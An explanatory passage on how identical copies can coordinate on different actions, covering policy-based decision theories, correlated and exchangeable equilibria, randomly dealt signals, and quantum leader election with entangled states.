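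The critic is right that the example proves version 1.0 doesn't rule out winning. But a designer who chooses one of two sets of winning beliefs and gives it to both copies has already made the choice that version 1.1 leaves to the player.

The critic also had doubts about returning to the shared starting point. A player that hasn't yet received a number controls both future copies by choosing a policy, but it is much less clear how a copy that has read "1" could control one that has read "2". Two players with no common past could also face the same game, and the critic expected them to be able to solve it. If so, the copies should also have a solution that doesn't require going back to before they received their numbers.

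There is little reason to expect a guaranteed solution for players with no common past. If they share no convention for pairing labels with options, each winning policy is as good as its reverse, and they have to choose the same one without shared names for the options, which Goranko and colleagues describe as beyond the reach of pure reasoning. Copies don't need such a general solution, because they can return to the starting point without an earlier agreement. They only have to ignore their numbers until they have chosen a policy.

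### Reaching an equilibrium and selecting one

In a later discussion, one participant suggested that assuming a rule for ties amounts to adopting version 1.1. Another disagreed, arguing that every decision theory needs a way to break ties and that version 1.0 would fail even if one winning outcome were better than the other.

Suppose each copy gets $12 if copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, but $10 for the reverse. Version 1.1 now has no tie to break and chooses "A if 1, B if 2". Whether the extra $2 helps a player who follows version 1.0 depends on how that player reasons. If it acts only on what it can prove, it gets stuck, because it can't prove what payoff would follow from taking A. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to take either option, copy 1 values A at $6 and B at $5, and copy 2 values B at $6 and A at $5, so they choose differently and each gets $12. If each assumes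 the other will take the same option, both options are worth nothing and the player faces a tie again.

The participant who defended the distinction then offered two games. In one, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. They win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has two pure equilibria, one better than the other, so the players have to select between them. Version 1.0 can do this if both players have the same decision procedure and observations. Each can reason that if the procedure chooses button 2, both will press it and get $200.

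In the other game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press. The instructions may be the same or different. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, so the players don't have to choose between equilibria. But according to the participant, version 1.0 can't reach it. A player told to press button 1 looks for a proof of what it would get if everyone who received that instruction obeyed. There is no such proof, because the other player may have received a different instruction. Version 1.1 compares policies such as "obey" and "always press button 1", and can prove that "obey" is worth $500. If each instruction is equally likely and the two players' instructions are independent, always pressing button 1 is worth only $175 on average.

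The example separates the two tasks, but only for players who act on proofs. Suppose instead that a player thinks the other will obey with probability *a* if the player obeys, and with probability *b* if the player disobeys. Obeying is worth 100 + 400*a* dollars, and disobeying is worth 100*b*. Since *b* can't be more than 1, disobeying is never better. The two options tie only if the player is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever the player does. So a player who works with probabilities will almost always obey under version 1.0 too.

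In the numbered-copies game, the copies need to consider how they would respond to each number to see that a winning policy exists. More than one policy wins, so they also need a tie-breaking rule to choose the same one.

### Did later theories return to version 1.0?

The same participant was puzzled that anthropic decision theory and functional decision theory had both dropped whole policies and gone back to version 1.0. The papers presenting these theories only partly support the claim that they did.

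Yudkowsky and Soares's printed formula for functional decision theory chooses an action for a single observation, so copy 1 compares only different responses to "1". Copy 2's action depends on the response to "2", and the formula doesn't specify how the two responses are connected, so the player gets stuck as before. But this formula is a simplification. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, and that the difference matters in some dilemmas with several agents, though not in any that their paper discusses.

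Anthropic decision theory is harder to classify. It deals mainly with players who don't know which of several copies they are, or which of several occasions it is. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, builds it from "linkings", which are restrictions on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach, such as "we will decide alike". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. A player who follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximizes expected utility assuming the linking holds.

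Armstrong notes that the linking "we will reach opposite decisions" is not self-confirming for identical agents, because both act on it in the same way and so decide alike. In the numbered-copies game, it leaves each copy indifferent between A and B, which is how version 1.0 gets stuck. But the definition also allows the linking "copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B". If both copies believe this, each does best by playing its part, so this linking is self-confirming, as is the reverse.

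The theory can therefore describe a winning plan, which version 1.0 has trouble doing, but it lacks version 1.1's fixed rule for choosing between two equally good plans. Armstrong acknowledges that there may be several self-confirming linkings and sets aside how agents would negotiate over them. In an example where players may value a coupon differently, he also leaves open whether they should decide before or after learning their own valuation. The theory is therefore incomplete on the points that matter most to numbered copies.

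### The cost of comparing whole policies

Comparing four policies is easy, but the number of policies grows extremely quickly with the number of possible observations. Suppose a player learns the answers to several yes-or-no questions and then chooses between two actions. Version 1.0 compares two actions however many answers the player has received. Version 1.1 has to consider every way of assigning an action to each possible set of answers:

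| Yes-or-no questions | Possible sets of answers | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

In general, with *n* questions that have *k* possible answers each, and *m* actions to choose from, the number of policies is *m* raised to the power *k*ⁿ. This number grows double-exponentially with *n*, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. The player also has to work out the expected utility of each policy, which takes more time.

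No shortcut works for every problem. For any policy, someone could design a game that rewards only that policy, so a player that skipped it might miss the only way to win. Faster methods therefore have to assume something about the problems the player will face. A player that plans everything at the start also plans when it knows least, and may fail to foresee some situations.

With ten copies, ten numbers and ten options, there are 10 billion policies, of which 10! = 3,628,800 give every copy a different option. One of these is "if your number is *k*, take the *k*th option", which the copies can find from the structure of the game without an exhaustive search.

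Dai hoped for a method that would also work for agents with different source code and preferences, and later posed a harder game in which the copies disagree about which winning outcome is better.

### Programs that need an identifier

Programmers face a similar problem when they write programs that may play against copies of themselves. In one online discussion, people considered a contest in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code. The programs need to choose different options, and the one that chooses A does better than the one that chooses B.

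A participant proposed that each player toss a coin and write the result, 0 or 1, into its program. Each program then compares the two bits and computes 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. It takes B if this number equals its own identifier, which is also 0 or 1, and A otherwise. Both programs compute the same number but have different identifiers, so they always take different options. The coin tosses give each player an equal chance of getting the better one.

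Another participant pointed out that two copies of the program would both take B if they had no identifiers. The proposer had assumed that the contest would supply identifiers, just as someone else gives Dai's copies their numbers. If it doesn't, each player can write a long random number into their program, and the programs can compare numbers to decide which one takes A, as the copies did by telephone.

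Programs with identifiers still need to use them in the same way. The proposed program cooperates only with its own type, and infinitely many other types would work equally well among themselves. Copies of one program automatically share a type, but programs by different authors may not.

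## Private signals that treat both players alike

If one winning role is worth more than the other, numbered copies who follow a fixed policy always give the better role to the same copy. A random signal can get the copies to act differently without favouring either, as a traffic light does with drivers.

### How a traffic light solves the problem

Two drivers reach a crossroads on different roads at the same moment. Each can go or wait, and they do well only if exactly one goes, so they are playing an anti-matching game. A traffic light shows green to one road and red to the other, and each road gets green half the time. Each driver expects the other to go on green and wait on red, and so does best to do the same.

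This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea from Robert Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’: Back to the roots*, describe it as a game with a mediator:

1. The mediator picks a pair of actions at random, using probabilities that both players know.
2. The mediator privately recommends to each player that player's half of the pair.
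3. Each player chooses an action and may ignore the recommendation.

The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by ignoring a recommendation while the other obeys. Let *P*(*a*, *s*) be the probability that the mediator recommends *a* to a player and *s* to the other. Then, for every recommendation *a* and every alternative *b*,

Σ *P*(*a*, *s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ Σ *P*(*a*, *s*) *u*(*b*, *s*),

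where each sum covers everything the mediator might recommend to the other player.

In the anti-matching game, let *h* be the probability of heads–heads, *t* the probability of tails–tails, and *d* the probability of each of the two winning pairs. A player who receives "heads" should obey if *d* ≥ *h*, and one who receives "tails" should obey if *d* ≥ *t*. Adding these conditions gives 2*d* ≥ *h* + *t*, so the players win at least half the time. With two independent fair coins they win exactly half the time, and with the traffic light, where *d* = ½, they always win.

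A private signal doesn't have to be secret. The driver at the red light knows perfectly well that the other light is green. In other games, secrecy matters. Aumann's own example, leaving out a third action that neither player uses, has these payoffs:

| | Gentle | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| **Gentle** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bold** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. The row player learns only whether it picked A, and is bold if it did. The column player learns only whether it picked C, and is bold if it did. Each player gets 5 on average, compared with 14/3 in the best Nash equilibrium of the full game. A row player who learns "not A" can't tell B from C, so being gentle is worth 4 on average and being bold 3.5. If that player knew it was B, being bold would be worth 7, and the player would no longer follow the arrangement. The penny players need only receive different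 signals, which don't have to be private.

### Why a public signal doesn't help

Suppose a single large screen replaces the two lights, and both drivers see it turn red or green at random. The screen works like a shared coin flip, so exact copies both go or both wait. A more informative screen that reads "north–south traffic may go" is enough for drivers who know which road they are on, because each can combine the message with a player number. Copies without numbers can't tell whether the message applies to them.

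Stein and colleagues study this restriction in general. Their identical players may observe the world imperfectly, but they measure the same things and interpret the results the same way. Their actions match perfectly if both rely on one weather report, and are only loosely related if each makes a forecast from separate measurements. In either case, given the true weather, the players act independently and with the same probabilities. Stein and colleagues call a correlated equilibrium that can arise this way an exchangeable equilibrium.

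For two actions, the test is that *d*² must not exceed *h* × *t*. The traffic light fails because *d*² is ¼ and *h* and *t* are both 0. Identical players who meet this test win at most half the time, the same limit that applied when a shared coin chose the weighting of two separate coins. Since players win at least half the time in every correlated equilibrium of the penny game, the only exchangeable one is the pair of fair coins.

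The traffic light's probabilities stay the same if the players change places, so it seems to treat both players alike. Stein and colleagues say that such a distribution breaks symmetry "implicitly", because players who read evidence in the same way could produce it only if something sent them different evidence.

### Two cards in two envelopes

A dealer can do this with two cards, one red and one black. The dealer shuffles them, seals each in an envelope, and puts one envelope in each room. Each copy opens its envelope and shows heads if the card is red and tails if it is black. They win every time, although each copy was equally likely to get the red card.

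The card works as a player number that the dealer assigns at random.

The small pack is essential. If the dealer uses a larger one, half red and half black, the two copies can receive the same colour:

| Cards in the pack | Chance that the copies get different colours |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 5/9 |
| 52 | 26/51, or about 0.51 |

In a pack of two, dealing the red card leaves only the black one. As the pack grows, removing one red card changes the proportions less, so the deal becomes more like two independent coin tosses.

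In a related characterisation, Stein and colleagues describe exchangeable equilibria as those that would still work with any number of identical players, each playing against all the others. Two envelopes can always hold different colours, but with three copies and only two colours, at least two copies would get the same colour.

### When each copy wants the better role

In Wei Dai's harder game, the players are identical except that they prefer different winning outcomes. We can call the actions "claim" and "yield". The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

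| | Claim | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | 0, 0 | 5, 4 |
| **Yield** | 4, 5 | 0, 0 |

Dai ruled out random choices and asked how such players could reach either of the good outcomes. He saw no principled way to choose between these outcomes, and suspected that only accidental details of how the players were built could determine which one they reached.

If we allow each player a coin, there are two natural answers. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each claims with some probability *p* that makes the other indifferent. Claiming is worth 5(1 − *p*) and yielding is worth 4*p*, so *p* = 5/9 and each player gets 20/9. But if we look for the best probability for both to use, each player's average payoff is

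5*p*(1 − *p*) + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 9*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = ½ and gives each player 9/4.

A fair private signal does much better than either. If a dealer's card assigns "claim" to one player and "yield" to the other, each gets 5 half the time and 4 half the time:

| Method | Chance that a player claims | Chance that the actions differ | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 5/9 | 49.4% | 20/9, or about 2.22 |
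| Best common mix | ½ | 50% | 9/4, or 2.25 |
| Fair private signal | ½ | 100% | 9/2, or 4.5 |

A player who receives "yield" would rather have received "claim", but has no reason to disobey. The other player will claim, so yielding earns 4 and claiming earns nothing.

The equilibrium differs from the best common mix for the same reason as in the allocation games of Kuzmics and colleagues. If one player flips a fair coin to decide whether to claim or yield, and the other treats that as fixed, claiming is worth 2.5 to the other player and yielding is worth 2. In equilibrium, both players therefore claim more than half the time and collide slightly more often than they would with fair coins.

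In general, if the better role has payoff *a* and the worse one *b*, the equilibrium gives each player *ab*/(*a* + *b*), the best common mix gives (*a* + *b*)/4, and the signal gives (*a* + *b*)/2. The gap between the equilibrium and the best common mix is (*a* − *b*)²/(4(*a* + *b*)), which is zero when the roles have equal payoffs, as in the penny game, and only 1/36 in Dai's game.

Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, calls the best common mix a mixed Kantian equilibrium, after Kant's principle of acting only as you could want everyone to act. The conflict is sharper in one of his examples, where the roles are worth 200 and 100 and matching is worth 10 or 6. The symmetric equilibrium is worth about 70 to each player, the best common mix about 79, and a fair signal 150. Istrate's players produce the signal themselves by exchanging random bits and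 combining them with their player numbers, much as the programs with identifiers did.

Finding the best common mix is easy in these games but can be extremely hard in larger ones. Suppose that matching always loses and that each pair of different actions either wins 1 or loses. Istrate uses an existing theorem which implies that the best common mix wins with probability 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the largest set of actions in which every pair wins. In the penny game, *k* is 2, so the probability is ½. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding *k* when there are hundreds of actions.

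The conflict of interest also makes signals less robust to dealing errors. Suppose the dealer mistakenly gives both players the same instruction with probability *e*. In the penny game, they should follow their cards as long as *e* is no more than ½. In Dai's game, a player with the "yield" card expects 4(1 − *e*) from yielding and 5*e* from claiming, so it stops obeying once *e* exceeds 4/9.

### Who decides what a signal means?

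In the online discussion of the penny games, one commenter argued that correlated equilibrium is usually a better model than Nash equilibrium because real players can take signals from their surroundings. Without traffic lights, people would have found some other signal, and the commenter suggested that this could even explain why people once consulted animal entrails. Nash equilibrium better suits a model that is meant to include everything in the players' surroundings.

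The post's author objected that the signals in a correlated equilibrium are "already semantic", meaning that the players already know how to interpret them. A mediator who says "heads" spares the players most of the task, which is agreeing what a signal means. Leaving out that problem makes the idea seem more powerful than it is.

Forges and Ray explain that any outcome players can reach in equilibrium with arbitrary signals, such as colours or weather, they can also reach with direct recommendations. But translating signals into recommendations takes as given how each player reads the signals. Two strangers who receive the dealer's cards may read the colours in opposite ways, as with the spade and the club, and then match every time.

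The objection is serious for strangers but not for exact copies, because copies read any signal in the same way. Laboratory evidence does little to resolve it for strangers. Forges and Ray report that a large majority of experimental subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, but a recommendation already has a meaning, and it is hard to tell why the subjects follow it.

The author also recalled that correlated equilibria are supposed to be easier to learn, and found this puzzling because adding signals should make a game more complicated. The commenter replied that in those results the signal is the history of play. Learners already have that history, and even very simple learners that remember only a few numbers can use it.

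The best-known result of this kind is from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). Their players follow a rule called regret-matching. After each round, a player calculates how much better it would have done had it played another action every time it played its current one, and switches with a probability proportional to that regret. Over time, the frequencies of the outcomes are certain to approach the set of correlated equilibria. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell prove a similar result for players who know only their available actions and past payoffs, and don't know how many others are playing.

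Suppose both copies follow the rule in the penny game and show heads in the first round. Each regrets not showing tails, so each switches with the same probability. If only the western copy switches, they win the second round. The eastern copy has now shown heads twice. Tails would have won the first round but lost the second, so it has no regret left. The western copy doesn't regret switching to tails either, so both repeat their choices and keep winning.

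This supports the commenter's reply, since the copies acquire usable signals without a mediator, though they still need independent coins. The theorem guarantees that the players will win about half their rounds or more in the long run, but they may not find an arrangement as good as a traffic light, because each player flipping a fair coin is also a correlated equilibrium.

Evolution can also give a signal its meaning. In 1976, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed animal contests between rivals that differ in some way. The difference may affect neither what they stand to gain nor who would win a fight, as when one animal simply reached a territory first. If the owner fights and the intruder retreats, neither does better by breaking the pattern alone, so the population can settle into that convention. The opposite convention, in which owners give way, would avoid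 fights just as well, though biologists consider it less plausible.

### A pair of particles with no red card

Dealing the copies different cards solves their problem by making their rooms different before either copy looks. Each room is equally likely to get the red card, but only one gets it in any actual deal. If the red card is in the eastern envelope, swapping the rooms would move it to the west. Copies in exactly identical rooms therefore can't have these envelopes.

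Quantum mechanics allows something stranger. A qubit is a particle, or another small system, that gives one of two results, 0 or 1, when someone makes a particular measurement on it. For two qubits, physicists write |01⟩ for the state in which the eastern one is sure to give 0 and the western one is sure to give 1. They can also prepare combinations of such states, such as

(|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2.

The number in front of each term is its amplitude, and squaring the amplitude's size gives the probability of that result. Here both amplitudes are 1/√2, so the results 01 and 10 each have probability ½, and 00 and 11 never occur. If each copy measures its qubit and shows heads for 0 and tails for 1, the copies always win.

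Exchanging the qubits turns |01⟩ into |10⟩ and |10⟩ into |01⟩, which leaves the sum unchanged. Before the measurement, nothing in the quantum state indicates which qubit will give 0. The qubits are entangled, meaning we can't describe the pair by giving a separate state for each qubit.

If each copy instead had its own separate qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the pair would behave like two fair coins. The following table compares three symmetrical states:

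| State of the two qubits | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Chance of anti-matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate qubits | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Entangled, always equal | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Entangled, always different | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

A different measurement distinguishes the last pair from two shuffled cards, whose results are fixed in advance. Physicists can test each qubit for two other states, "plus", which is (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and "minus", which is (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Rewriting the entangled state using these gives (|plus, plus⟩ − |minus, minus⟩)/√2, so the two results always match. If the qubits had been fixed as 01 or 10, like the cards, they would match only half the time. The copies can therefore use this one state to win either penny game for certain, as long as both choose the right measurement for that game.

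This doesn't show that every theory with hidden facts is false. The rooms are exactly alike only if the quantum state describes them completely. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as David Bohm's, particles have definite positions that the quantum state leaves out, and these could make the rooms different from the start.

### Quantum leader election

Computer scientists have used entanglement to get around the impossibility of electing a leader among identical machines. D'Hondt and Panangaden (2006), in *The Computational Power of the W and GHZ states*, point out that if two machines share a suitable entangled pair, each can measure its half, and the one that gets 1 becomes the leader. This takes one step and never fails. D'Hondt and Panangaden compare it to giving each machine a sealed envelope with a note inside saying whether it is the leader.

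A network is anonymous here if all the machines start in the same non-quantum state and run the same program, and if their shared quantum state doesn't change when the machines trade places. Any election that is certain to work in such a network is provably fair, with each machine equally likely to win.

For three machines, they use the W state,

(|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩)/√3,

in which exactly one machine is sure to get 1. For tasks in which all the machines must agree, they use the GHZ state, (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, in which all get the same result. These are many-player versions of the two penny games. D'Hondt and Panangaden also claimed that the W state and close relatives of it are the only states of their kind that make an election certain to succeed.

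That claim was too strong, because machines can elect a leader without a W-like state. *W-like states are not Necessary for Totally Correct Quantum Anonymous Leader Election* (Alexander Norton, 2014) describes a state for three or more machines in which one machine always gets a different result from all the others, though the odd result may be 0 or 1. The machines announce their results, and the odd one out becomes the leader. Norton also found that four machines sharing a GHZ state, which would otherwise give them all the same result, can turn it into his state by all performing the same operation on their own qubits.

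Machines can't create entanglement using only ordinary messages and operations on their own qubits, so D'Hondt and Panangaden's machines receive it in advance. Tani, Kobayashi and Matsumoto let the machines send qubits to each other instead, in *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* (2007), the full version of work first published in 2005. If the machines know how many of them there are, they can elect a leader in any connected network, without error and within a fixed time. No ordinary procedure can guarantee this, even if the machines share unlimited random numbers.

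For two copies, the procedure works roughly as follows. Each copy prepares a qubit that is equally likely to give 0 or 1. They then jointly test whether the qubits are equal or different, without learning either value. If they are different, the pair is now in the state (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, and the copies measure it and win.

If the answer is "equal", the pair is in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Copies with ordinary coins would have to toss again and might keep tying. These copies can rescue the tie by both performing the same operation. One that works turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into *i*(|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, where *i* is the square root of −1. Each part of the old state then contributes to all four results. Leaving out a common factor of 1/√2, the amplitudes are:

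| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 00 part | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| From the 11 part | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The amplitudes for equal results cancel, so the copies are certain to get different results. Ordinary coins can't guarantee this because probabilities are never negative and so can't cancel. With *n* machines, the simpler of Tani and colleagues' two procedures repeats a phase of this kind *n* − 1 times.

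The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. Tani and colleagues acknowledge that their procedures would sometimes fail in practice because real equipment has noise and limited precision, and that ordinary random elections are good enough for many purposes. *Computing on Anonymous Quantum Network* (2010) later reduced the amount of communication needed. *A Fast Exact Quantum Algorithm for Solitude Verification* (2016) cites an experimental demonstration of quantum leader election with optical equipment, which Okubo and colleagues published in 2008.

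### Where the symmetry goes

The copies start in symmetrical rooms but end up showing different faces, which the earlier proof seemed to rule out. On the usual textbook account, measurement outcomes are random, so the proof doesn't apply and only the probabilities have to be symmetrical.

The many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, has no such element of chance. The quantum state always develops deterministically, and a measurement produces a branch for each possible result. Once both copies have measured their qubits and put down their pennies, the total state is

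(|east heads, west tails⟩ + |east tails, west heads⟩)/√2.

Swapping the rooms turns each branch into the other, so the total state is as symmetrical as it was at the start. Yet the copies have won in both branches. With two separate qubits, there would be four branches of equal weight, and the copies would have won in two of them.

The proof still correctly shows that the total state stays symmetrical. But its final step, from a symmetrical state to matching pennies, depends on the assumption that the eastern penny shows either heads or tails, not both. In the many-worlds picture, each penny shows a definite face only within a branch, and a branch need not be symmetrical.
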